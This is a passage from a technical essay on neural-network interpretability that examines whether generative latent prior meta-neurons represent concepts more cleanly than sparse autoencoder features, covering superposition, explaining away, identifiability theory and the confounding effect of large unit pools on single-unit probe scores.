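If the network drops the second feature, its best estimate of that feature is the constant p, and the average squared error is p(1 − p). If it stores both and recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), the error is zero when only one is present. When both are present, they cancel and both outputs are zero, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing both is better whenever p is below one third. At p = 1%, it lowers the error from 0.0099 to 0.0002.

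Without the ReLU, the network would output −1 for the second feature whenever only the first was present, and the average error would be 2p, which is worse than dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so its features can overlap much less. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 8B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size. If 100 other features are present at strength 1, their contributions to the reading of one feature partly cancel and typically total about 10/64, or 0.16. Later layers can still detect a feature with a strength near 1 despite this error.

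### Room for more units

If neurons are mixed because a network has too few of them, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka suggest in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), more units should help. The GLP for Llama 1B has 196,608 meta-neurons for an activation with 2,048 coordinates, or 96 per coordinate. But each of its 24 blocks has only four per coordinate, and later blocks may repeat features from earlier ones. The GLP therefore probably can't represent 196,608 different features with a separate unit for each.

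The number of units also can't fully explain the GLP's higher scores. On Llama 8B, the GLP has 98,304 units and the SAE has 131,072, yet the GLP's average single-unit score is 0.11 higher. On Llama 1B, the GLP has twelve times as many units as the SAE, but its lead is only slightly larger, at 0.14. Luo and colleagues see no noticeable relationship between the number of units and the score.

Extra units that only take weighted sums of the activation would not separate overlapping features, because each unit would pick up every feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to its weights. The network has to infer which features produced these sums, and information about which combinations of features are common helps it do so.

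### Using how often features occur

The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five features in two dimensions, illustrates this decision. The features, numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, have directions of length 1, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1. The readings are cos 72° = 0.309 along its neighbours, 2 and 5, and −0.809 along 3 and 4. A threshold slightly above 0.309 removes all the stray readings, so it is easy to identify one feature at a time.

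Two features at a time are harder. Features 2 and 5 lie on either side of feature 1, and their sideways components cancel:

W₂ + W₅ = 2 cos 72° × W₁ = 0.618 W₁.

Together, they produce the same activation as feature 1 at strength 0.618. If strengths can vary, no method can determine with certainty which features are present, even from a clean activation.

A density model can still choose the more probable explanation. Suppose a feature's strength is always 1 when present, each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the noise level is t = 0.1. The noisy reading along feature 1 averages 0.9 when only feature 1 is present and 0.556 when features 2 and 5 are present instead. The standard deviation is 0.1 in both cases, so a reading of 0.728, halfway between the two averages, fits both explanations equally well.

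But feature 1 occurs alone with probability p(1 − p)⁴, or about 1 in 104, while features 2 and 5 occur together without the others with probability p²(1 − p)³, or about 1 in 10,300. The odds are (1 − p)/p, or 99 to 1, in favour of feature 1. The best estimate of the clean activation along W₁ is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.618, or 0.996.

A fixed linear read-out can't make this choice, because it scales every reading by the same factor. The best factor for this example is 0.74, which turns 0.728 into 0.54.

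Favouring the more probable explanation also causes mistakes. It lowers the reading at which the two explanations are equally likely from 0.728 to 0.594, and about 35% of genuine pairs give a reading above 0.594. Even a perfect density model would judge those pairs more likely to be feature 1. It should get rare combinations wrong most often.

When features don't occur independently, a density model can also learn which ones go together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The features in each set appeared together, and the network gave them nearly perpendicular directions, so only features from different sets overlapped much. If a host arranged its baseball and chemistry features this way, the same reading might indicate either a pitcher or a catalyst, but the presence of other baseball features would show that it was a pitcher.

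### Explaining away

In the example with the halfway reading, the network only had to distinguish between two explanations. Giving each feature its own unit also requires the unit for feature 2 to respond when features 2 and 5 occur together, and a single layer can't do this.

Suppose the unit for feature 2 takes one weighted sum of the activation and turns on above a threshold, as an SAE feature usually does. It should be off when no feature is present and when only feature 1 is present. But the activation for features 2 and 5 together lies on the straight line between those two activations. A weighted sum changes steadily along a line, so if it is below the threshold at both ends, it is also below the threshold in between. Whatever weights the unit uses, it must either stay off when features 2 and 5 are present or turn on wrongly in one of the other two cases.

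With two layers, the network can correct the reading. Let r₁ and r₂ be the readings along features 1 and 2, and let the second layer compute

r₂ − 0.809 × ReLU(r₁ − 0.618).

| Features present | r₁ | r₂ | Corrected reading for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 alone | 1 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0.309 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.191 |

The uncorrected reading r₂ is higher when feature 1 is present alone than when feature 2 is present with feature 5. The correction removes feature 1's contribution to r₂ only when r₁ is too high for features 2 and 5 to have produced it. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because once feature 1 accounts for the signal, the signal no longer counts as evidence for feature 2. A complete detector would need further corrections, because features 1 and 3 together look like a weaker feature 2.

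In thousands of dimensions, two features will rarely add up to a third this neatly. The stray contributions will usually be smaller and more numerous, but a network can still subtract the expected contributions of the features it has already identified, as Yun and colleagues' diffusion model does.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general limit on single-layer encoders. Solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation can find its features, but this is slow. An SAE instead uses one trained encoder to estimate the features in a single pass. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

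O'Neill and colleagues consider N features stored in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N and up to K features are present at once, with K at least 2. They prove that a single-layer SAE encoder can't recover all such combinations exactly, even when recovery is possible. According to the theory of compressed sensing, the features and their strengths are recoverable if the directions are suitable and M is at least about K log(N/K). With a million features and 100 present at once, K log(N/K) is about 920, so Llama 8B's 4,096 dimensions might be enough, although the theory leaves a constant factor open.

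The proof supposes that such an encoder exists. When only feature j is present, unit i must be off, so feature j's contribution to unit i's weighted sum can't be positive. When both features are present, their contributions add up, and unit i must still output the exact strength of feature i, so feature j's contribution must be zero. Since this holds for every pair, the encoder would need N independent weighted sums, but an activation with M dimensions can supply only M.

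By this theorem's strict standard, an encoder fails if it gets even one possible combination slightly wrong. O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier results in which single-layer encoders recover most typical combinations with high probability. The theorem does not apply to encoders with more layers, because they can correct their first estimates, but training may not find the right corrections.

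The size of the gap in practice therefore has to be measured. In one experiment, O'Neill and colleagues stored 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time, and trained encoders to predict the features' known strengths. The predictions of an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons had a correlation with the true strengths about 0.1 higher than those of an SAE encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the networks also had to learn the features' directions, the deeper encoders recovered the directions about 10% better but predicted the strengths only slightly better.

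The team then trained both kinds of encoder on activations from GPT-2 Small, with the same sparsity penalty and 16,896 features each. For 500 random features from each encoder, GPT-4o wrote a description based on the tokens that activated the feature most. A second copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which penalizes both missed activations and false alarms, was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for the SAE. This method comes closer to testing selectivity than a single-unit probe does, but a description based only on the strongest activations can leave out what a unit does at lower values.

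We can't be sure that better recovery of overlapping features caused this improvement. O'Neill and colleagues also tried sparse coding, which should have little or no amortisation gap because it solves the optimisation problem for each activation, and its features scored about 0.6 too. They suspect that they trained the sparse coding poorly, and they write that the deeper encoder's advantage needs further investigation.

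The deeper encoder trained with an ordinary SAE loss, without learning to remove noise. If explaining away makes meta-neurons clean, the cause may be the GLP's depth rather than its training to remove noise, and an SAE with a deeper encoder might do as well. But depth can't explain the baseball unit, which is in the GLP's first block.

### What the sparsity penalty does

An SAE has its own way of choosing between explanations. If an activation is h and dictionary entry i has direction dᵢ and strength zᵢ, a common version of the SAE trains to minimise

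|h − Σzᵢdᵢ|² + λΣ|zᵢ|,

where λ sets the size of the sparsity penalty. In the pentagon, explaining an activation of 0.618 W₁ with feature 1 costs 0.618λ, while explaining it with features 2 and 5 costs 2λ. The penalty therefore favours feature 1, as a density model would if all five features were rare and independent.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) describes SAE training as a search for the most probable explanation under fixed assumptions about how features occur. The penalty depends only on the features' strengths, so it would still favour feature 1 over features 2 and 5 even if those two usually occurred together and feature 1 was much rarer. A density model would learn to favour the pair in that case.

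The penalty can also make a feature miss part of its concept. Suppose a host represents baseball and pitchers along perpendicular directions, and every text about a pitcher is also about baseball. For such a text, an SAE can use both features at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. Or its pitcher feature can point halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2. This reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ, and the baseball feature stays off. Researchers call this absorption because the pitcher feature takes over some of the baseball feature's cases. If 30% of the baseball examples are about pitchers, those examples tie with the negatives, and the baseball feature scores at most 0.85.

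In a larger dictionary, a baseball feature may split into separate features for players, results and stadiums, with no general feature left. If each covered a third of the baseball examples, the best single-unit score would be 0.67, even though the three together would cover them all. This could help explain why Hinjos and Urcelay usually needed several SAE features to match one meta-neuron, but mixed SAE features could also produce that result.

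A GLP has no penalty on active units, so it has no such incentive to turn the baseball unit off for pitchers. But it shares another weakness with SAEs because it models each token separately, without direct access to neighbouring tokens. Mencattini and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in vision models, where each activation describes a patch of an image. The SAE features often had holes inside the objects they should have covered. When the team changed the training to encourage neighbouring patches to share features, the SAEs recovered known features better in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the features matched concepts more closely, but the reconstructions were less accurate.

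### Where unpacking should fail

If two concepts always occur together at the same relative strength, their activations vary only along the sum of the two directions. A single concept could produce the same activations, so a second unit would not improve the density model's fit.

The host network may also merge concepts that occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store three pairs of features in two dimensions. The features in a pair were always present together, but their strengths varied independently. The networks stored all six features when each pair was present less than about 5% of the time, but merged every pair into one direction when each was present about 25% to 50% of the time. The merged direction preserves the sum of the two strengths but loses their difference, so no model of the activations can recover that difference.

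Hierarchies cause a different problem. In the pitcher example, activations fall into three groups: those without baseball, those with baseball but no pitcher, and those with both. A density model could identify these groups with one unit for baseball and another for pitchers, or with one unit for pitchers and another for all other baseball. Both arrangements can describe the distribution perfectly, but in the second, no unit covers baseball as a whole, and the best score would again be 0.85.

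Some concepts may not have a single direction. Suppose a host places the days of the year evenly around a circle. A unit that reads along the direction for mid-July could pick out the days of summer, but no single weighted sum could pick out the days in 31-day months, because they are scattered around the circle. To remove noise, a GLP would have to learn the shape of the circle, and could cover the circle with several units that each respond to one arc. But if every day is equally common, the density is the same all the way around, so an arc from mid-July to mid-September is as useful as one for August. Similarly, a GLP could divide a map of places into patches that help it remove noise, but the patches would not have to follow national borders.

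### Superposition inside the GLP

A GLP may also need to represent more features than it has room for. The GLP for Llama 8B passes a vector with 8,192 coordinates between blocks. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap. Each block has 16,384 meta-neurons, and if a block needed to detect more features than that, some features would have to share meta-neurons. Since the GLP contains nonlinear functions and its features are presumably rare, it could benefit from packing features together, as the host does.

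The probing scores are consistent with some superposition among the meta-neurons, since a probe on all of them does better on average than a probe on the best single one. The gap might come from superposition or from tasks that depend on several clean units, and Luo and colleagues do not test which explanation is right.

If GLPs do pack features, they should represent the rarest and weakest ones worst. In the five-feature example, Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer than the others. When it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution changed from a pentagon to one that dropped that feature and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. The most a feature can affect a GLP's loss depends on the variance it adds to the activations, which is p(1 − p)a² for a feature with probability p and strength a. A feature with strength 4 adds 0.16 if it is present 1% of the time, but only 0.0016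 if it is present 0.01% of the time.

A GLP might therefore give common, strong concepts clean units while mixing or ignoring rare ones. One could check this by plotting single-unit scores against how often each concept occurs in the GLP's training data and how strongly the host represents it. The set of 110 protein annotations is not ideal for this because it excludes rare ones.

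## Why can a perfect density model still have mixed units?

Even a GLP that fitted its data perfectly would not have to give each concept its own unit. The training loss depends only on the velocity the network predicts. The distribution of activations determines the best prediction, but many arrangements of hidden units can produce it, and all of them have the same low loss.

### Two concepts and three mixed units

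Suppose one layer of a network has worked out whether two concepts are present, baseball (g₁) and chess (g₂), each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The next layer could pass them on with one unit each, or it could use these three units:

h₁ = ReLU(g₁ + g₂), h₂ = ReLU(g₁ − g₂), h₃ = ReLU(g₂ − g₁).

| Concepts present | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | (h₁ + h₂ − h₃)/2 | (h₁ − h₂ + h₃)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
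| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseball only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns equal g₁ and g₂ in every case. Since later layers take weighted sums of the units, they can recover both concepts exactly and produce the same output as before. Yet h₁ responds when either concept is present, h₂ when baseball appears without chess, and h₃ when chess appears without baseball.

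A single-unit probe would hardly reveal this. Suppose we use h₂ to detect baseball. It is 0 on every example without baseball and 1 on every baseball example without chess. If a share *r* of the baseball examples also involve chess, h₂ is 0 on those too, so they tie with the negatives and the AUC is 1 − *r*/2. That is 0.995 when *r* is 1%, and it falls to 0.75 only when half the baseball examples involve chess.

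If each concept occurs independently in 1% of texts, h₁ scores 0.995 for both, so a researcher looking for the best unit for each concept could pick h₁ both times.

The example also works for GLPs, which use SiLU instead of ReLU. It relies on the equation ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, which holds for SiLU too. Four SiLU units could therefore produce the same output, as long as the second weighted sum in each meta-neuron stays constant.

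### Hidden variables that the data cannot determine

A similar problem arises in latent-variable models, which draw hidden variables z from a distribution called the prior and then turn them into data x. Such a model is identifiable if only one choice of its parameters gives the observed distribution of x.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how a perfect density model can have mixed units. If the hidden variables z are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, we can rotate z and then undo the rotation as the first step of generating the data x. The distributions of z and x stay the same, but each new hidden variable is a blend of the old ones.

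*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) illustrates the effect with a model of faces whose three variables are head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After one rotation, the first variable becomes 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. The model can reconstruct faces as well as before, but the variable no longer represents a single feature.

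Gaussian data can't determine how hidden variables were mixed. A matrix that mixes n hidden variables into n observed ones has n² entries, but the data supply only about n²/2 different covariances (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

Non-Gaussian hidden variables don't solve the problem if any nonlinear function can mix them. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. For example, a person's height is independent of their weight percentile among people of the same height, because every percentile is equally common at every height. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so they could be the two independent variables behind data on people's heights and weights. But weight and a person's height percentile among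 people of the same weight fit the data equally well.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Suppose z consists of two or more independent variables with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet almost everywhere each entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A representation that separates the entries of z must therefore mix those of f(z). Since z and f(z) can generate the same data, no method that uses only the data can determine which one's entries to separate.

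We can build such a function for two variables that are uniform between 0 and 1. We convert each value to the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. This maps (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82) and (0.6, 0.5) to (0.57, 0.57), so changing only the first original variable changes both new ones.

The theorem applies only to independent variables, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also requires the variables to have a density, and an idealised rare concept doesn't have one because it is often exactly zero.

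More importantly, the theorem is about the latent variables of a generative model, and meta-neurons are not latent variables. The closest thing to z in a GLP is the random noise it starts from when generating an activation. Meta-neurons are intermediate steps in the GLP's calculation, which has no prior over them. The theorem therefore applies to them only by analogy, whereas the baseball and chess example is directly about hidden units.

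The analogy may also be too pessimistic. The theorem allows a very broad class of functions f because it assumes the rest of the generative model can undo whatever f does. The later blocks of a GLP have a fixed size and form, so they can't undo every possible mixture.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how often disentanglement happens in practice. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods at six settings each, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of images. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on other images.

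Two GLPs trained with different recipes could reach the same loss with very different units. Luo and colleagues did find that a GLP's loss, which can be computed without labels, predicts its single-unit scores, but their GLPs all followed one recipe and differed mainly in size and amount of training.

### When there is only one answer

Independent variables can be recovered from a linear mixture if they are non-Gaussian. Suppose two independent coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the four possible points into (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). The new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, apart from swapping them or reversing their signs.

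In general, if data have the form x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the entries of s are independent and non-Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines the entries of s, except for their order and scale. Researchers usually credit this result to Pierre Comon's paper *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994), although Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

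This result is encouraging for GLPs, because the superposition hypothesis also describes an activation as a weighted sum of features, and rare features are far from Gaussian. However, the basic theorem assumes as many features as coordinates, while superposition means there are more. Real concepts also often occur together, so they aren't independent.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would not guarantee clean meta-neurons. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of a probabilistic model, not of any method for fitting it. If the distribution of activations determines the concepts' directions, a perfect density model contains enough information to work them out. Independent component analysis finds them by explicitly searching for independent coordinates. A GLP does not search for such coordinates, and it can represent the same distribution without a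 unit for each direction.

For nonlinear mixtures, extra information about each example can restore a unique answer. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) pair each example x with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time it was recorded. They then train a classifier to distinguish real pairs from pairs with a randomised u.

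The auxiliary variable u helps because a wrong set of hidden variables would have to stay independent at every value of u. Suppose two independent Gaussian variables both have variance 1 when u = 1. Rotating them by any angle gives two variables that are also independent. But if their variances are 1 and 4 when u = 2, a 45-degree rotation gives correlated variables at that value of u, so we can rule that rotation out.

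Khemakhem and colleagues extended this approach to variational autoencoders (VAEs), a common kind of latent-variable model. Their theorem requires the hidden variables to be independent at each value of u. If there are n hidden variables and u changes k parameters of each variable's distribution, u must take at least nk + 1 values, and the parameters must vary in sufficiently different ways. Under some further conditions, the data then determine the hidden variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. One exception occurs when the variables are Gaussian and u changes only their means, because rotated versions of the variables can fit the data equally well.

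In a test with five artificial variables and 40 values of u, the variables their model recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. But the theory assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that it gives no guidance on how many examples are enough.

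The GLPs that Luo and colleagues probed have no auxiliary variable. They receive the noise level, but it is random and carries no information about the text. The version trained on all 16 layers of Llama 1B also receives the layer number. Even if the layer number counted as an auxiliary variable, its 16 values could determine at most 15 hidden variables. The theorem would also require the same hidden variables to produce activations in the same way at every layer, which is unlikely.

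The preceding tokens, or the token's document, would be more promising. Baseball and chess features are probably common in different documents, which could help separate them. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together in future work, though their aim is to capture structure across positions.

### What the network and its training favour

Even without such extra information, a network's design and training can make some solutions more likely than others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution when real data have suitable structure. VAEs, a well-studied example, often separate the factors behind their data although nobody designed them to.

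Rolínek and colleagues traced this to an incidental feature of VAE training. A VAE's encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each hidden variable. Training adds noise with those variances to the means, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the result. The training objective penalizes low noise. If the noise could have any covariance, rotating the hidden variables would not change the objective. But researchers normally make the noise in each variable independent of the noise in the others, probably for convenience, so rotating the variables can change the objective.

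In one of their examples, a decoder turns two hidden variables x and y into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise in x and y has variances σ_x² and σ_y², it adds an average squared error of

50σ_x² + 3σ_y².

The penalty in effect fixes the product σ_xσ_y. The best solution gives x, the important variable, little noise and y much more. With a product of 1, the lowest error is 24.5. Rotating the hidden variables by 45 degrees changes the two numbers in the formula to 30.5 and 22.5, so both variables need low noise, and the lowest error rises to 52.4. Training therefore favours axes that separate influential variables from less influential ones.

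Rolínek and colleagues then removed a β-VAE's restriction on the noise. A β-VAE is a VAE with an adjustable weight on the penalty. The table shows its disentanglement scores (maximum 1) for dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, and for two artificial datasets.

| Data | β-VAE | β-VAE without the restriction | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Artificial, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
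| Artificial, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Removing the restriction lowered the scores on all three datasets, although the scores have wide margins of error. The apparently general ability of VAEs to find factors seems to come mostly from this one restriction.

GLPs can't benefit in the same way. Their noise is in the input rather than the hidden units, and it is equally strong in every direction, so it doesn't favour any axes. Instead, the nonlinearity ties meta-neurons to particular axes by acting on each one separately, as the first section explained.

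This nonlinearity leaves less freedom than the baseball and chess example suggests. In a network with a single layer of ReLU units, the slope of the output can change only where at least one unit turns on. In the example, h₂ and h₃ both turn on along the line g₁ = g₂, but their effects on the slope cancel when the network recovers g₁. They can cancel because the network only has to pass g₁ on unchanged, so the slope doesn't need to change.

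Removing noise requires a unit that reads along the concept's direction. The best estimate of a rare concept stays near zero until the reading along that direction passes a threshold. A single layer of ReLU units can reproduce a sharp threshold exactly only if one of the units reads along that direction and turns on at the threshold. This supports the idea that training to remove noise encourages clean units.

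The argument is weaker for a real GLP. The best estimate rises smoothly, without a sharp corner, so a wide layer could approximate it with units that respond to other directions. Once one block has detected a concept, later blocks can also mix it with others without increasing the loss. Still, the search for the best single unit covers all the blocks, so a concept needs a clean unit in only one of them to score well.

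The width of the network could make mixed units more or less likely. The mixed arrangement for baseball and chess needs three units where two would do, so a shortage of units would count against it. But the same shortage would also favor packing several features into each unit. Luo and colleagues found early on that a GLP had to be wide enough relative to the activations to generate them well. They give no sign of having chosen the width to make the units cleaner.

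The training algorithm may also matter. Plain gradient descent treats all directions in the space of weights alike, but the widely used Adam algorithm adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its path through that space depends on the axes. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments with noise, the choice of algorithm affected how sparse the neurons became.

### Does a GLP make "no structural assumptions"?

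Luo and colleagues write that a GLP "imposes no structural assumptions" and contrast it with SAEs, which assume sparse features. This is largely fair as a claim about the distribution. A large enough GLP could in principle model clusters, curves and dependencies of almost any shape, although it does assume that tokens can be modeled separately.

Saying that a GLP makes no assumptions does not fairly describe how its meta-neurons come to match human concepts. If it made none, nothing would favour units that match concepts over the many mixed arrangements that fit equally well. So if meta-neurons do separate concepts reliably, some feature of the GLP or its training must favour that solution.

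One possible explanation is the choice of which numbers to read. Luo and colleagues read the gated values inside each block. They could also have read the vector that passes between blocks, but that vector has no privileged basis. Treating the gated values as the GLP's units assumes that concepts will line up with the axes on which the nonlinearity acts.

Standardising the activations also affects the result. Suppose two concepts have the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second coordinate has three times the standard deviation of the first. After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, the directions are only 37 degrees apart. Standardising also determines which concepts the noise hides most, because the noise is equally strong in every standardised direction. It could make some concepts easier to separate and others harder, depending on how the host arranges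 them.

The data have to be suitable too. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions about the model, which lead it to particular solutions, and assumptions about the data, which make those solutions the right ones. A preference for sparse units helps only if the host represents concepts as sparse features. Llama and ESM-2 may represent them this way, but both are transformers trained to predict missing or upcoming parts of a sequence. The same preference could give worse units on a host that represents concepts differently.

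The main assumptions of SAEs are explicit in the training loss, so critics can examine them and propose alternatives. The assumptions that matter for meta-neurons are harder to identify because they are spread across the architecture, data preparation and training. Rolínek and colleagues found the important assumption in VAEs by removing it and measuring what changed. Neither study of GLPs reports such an experiment on its meta-neurons.

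## Could the higher scores be an artefact of how units are counted and chosen?

A single-unit score is the score of the best unit found in a search, so it depends on how many units are searched as well as on how good they are. GLPs usually have far more units than the representations they are compared with. Hinjos and Urcelay widened their search further by reading every meta-neuron at noise levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and treating the three readings as separate candidates.

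| Candidates in the search | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | ESM-2-8M | ESM-2-650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 2,048 | 4,096 | 320 | 1,280 |
| Host MLP neurons | 8,192 | 14,336 | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| SAE features | 16,384 | 131,072 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Meta-neurons | 196,608 | 98,304 | 30,720 | 122,880 |
| Meta-neurons, counting each noise level | 196,608 | 98,304 | 92,160 | 368,640 |

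Luo and colleagues find no noticeable relationship between the number of units and the score, but they base this on a comparison of GLPs with SAEs. SAE features lose points through ties at zero, so an SAE can score badly however many features it has.

The host's MLP neurons make a better comparison. The GLP has 24 times as many units as the MLP layer on Llama 1B and only 7 times as many on Llama 8B, but its lead is 0.05 on both. On the two protein models the ratio is 72, and the lead is 0.026 on the smaller model and 0.082 on the larger. The leads don't follow the ratios, which suggests that the size of the pool isn't the main cause, though it could still make a smaller contribution.

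### Luck

Suppose a concept leaves no trace in any unit, and a researcher has 100 positive and 100 negative examples. With *m* positives and *n* negatives, the AUC of a useless unit varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1)/(12mn)),

which is 0.041 here. The best of 196,608 independent units would reach about 0.69 by chance, and the best of 2,048 about 0.65. A large pool can therefore look better on the data used for the search even when every unit in it is worthless.

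On fresh examples, these lucky units score 0.5 on average. Both teams report scores on test examples that weren't used to choose the unit, so this luck can't have raised their averages. Luo and colleagues also shortlist the same number of units of every kind, 512, to compare on the validation data. If anything, adding useless units to a pool can lower the test score, since a lucky one may be chosen over a better unit.

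### Random units that carry some signal

A large pool of units has another advantage that held-out testing doesn't remove. Activations contain information about concepts, and a random weighted sum of an activation's coordinates captures a little of the information about each one. Among enough random sums, one will capture a lot of the information about a given concept, and it will still do so on new data. Its score would be genuine, but would not be a result of the GLP's training.

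A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two round Gaussian clouds in 2,048 dimensions, and the best weighted sum separates them with an AUC of 0.92, the average dense score for Llama 1B's residual stream. A unit that reads at an angle θ to the best direction then has an AUC of

Φ(1.405 × cos θ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In so many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the best one. The largest cosine among 196,608 of them would be about 0.10, for an AUC of 0.56.

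That is not a convincing reason to dismiss random units, because the same model gives 0.54 or 0.55 for the best of the 2,048 residual-stream coordinates, which actually scores 0.77. A few directions hold much of the variance in the activations, so the values of most units depend mainly on those directions. A random unit therefore has a better chance of lining up with a concept than it would if the variance were equal in every direction.

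We can allow for this crudely by lowering the number of dimensions until the best coordinate's predicted score matches its actual score. This happens at about 42 dimensions for Llama 1B and, starting from its dense score of 0.94, at about 58 for Llama 8B. The table compares the scores that the best random units would then reach with the actual scores. The estimates come from this model, not from either study.

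| Pool | Llama 1B, random | Llama 1B, real | Llama 8B, random | Llama 8B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the residual-stream coordinates | 0.77 (fitted) | 0.77 | 0.77 (fitted) | 0.77 |
| As many as the host's MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| As many as the meta-neurons | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The number of meta-neurons could explain most of their lead for Llama 1B, but not for Llama 8B, where random units would score 0.07 lower than the meta-neurons and lower than the host's own neurons too. The Llama 8B result is therefore the stronger evidence that training a GLP produces good units, although Luo and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on Llama 1B.

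This rough model treats 113 very different tasks as one average task and assumes that all the units are independent. Meta-neurons in different blocks may be near-copies of each other, which would leave fewer distinct units to choose from. In an untrained GLP, each meta-neuron would also multiply two random sums and lose most of its signal whenever the gate was closed. For both reasons, a real untrained GLP would probably score below these estimates.

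Judging by the model, a large pool also brings slowly diminishing returns. On Llama 1B, ten times as many random units add only about 0.025 to the score. At that rate, counting each meta-neuron at three noise levels would add about 0.01 in the protein study, and less in practice because the three readings of a unit are closely related. Repeats could even fill the shortlist, leaving as few as 171 different meta-neurons in its 512 places. An extra 0.01 would be a noticeable part of the 0.026 lead over MLP neurons on the smaller host, but only a small part of the 0.082 lead on the larger one.

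Researchers could replace these estimates with a measurement by probing an untrained GLP with the same architecture and number of units, using the same shortlist and tests. Neither study reports such a control. If an untrained GLP for Llama 1B did score 0.82, training would account for only 0.02 of the score that Luo and colleagues report.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control on SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with uncomfortable results. They trained SAEs in which some of the weights kept their random starting values. They worked mainly with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and gave each SAE 73,728 features. In one version the decoder stayed random, so the encoder had to learn to work with arbitrary directions. In another the encoder stayed random, and training could change only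 the thresholds and the decoder.

They then looked for the best single feature for concepts such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news article. At one typical setting, the fully trained SAE and the version with a random decoder both reached an accuracy of 0.70, and the version with a random encoder reached 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary can inflate such scores by itself, because some of its tens of thousands of features will inevitably correlate with a concept.

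The random encoder is the closer parallel to an untrained GLP. A probe uses the encoder's output, so it still gets trained units when only the decoder is random. With a random encoder, the direction each unit responds to is fixed before training. That version achieved three quarters of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, leaving it 0.05 behind. Meta-neurons also lead MLP neurons on Llama by only 0.05, although accuracy and AUC are different scales.

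The difference was much larger in a test that started from the units rather than the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 features at random from each SAE and tested them much as O'Neill and colleagues did. One language model described each feature, and a second copy used the description to predict which texts would activate it. These predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE, but with a random encoder, accuracy was above 70% for only about 30% of the features. Searching for the best unit for each concept can hide that most units in the pool are hard to interpret, and Luo and colleagues' search could hide this about meta-neurons.

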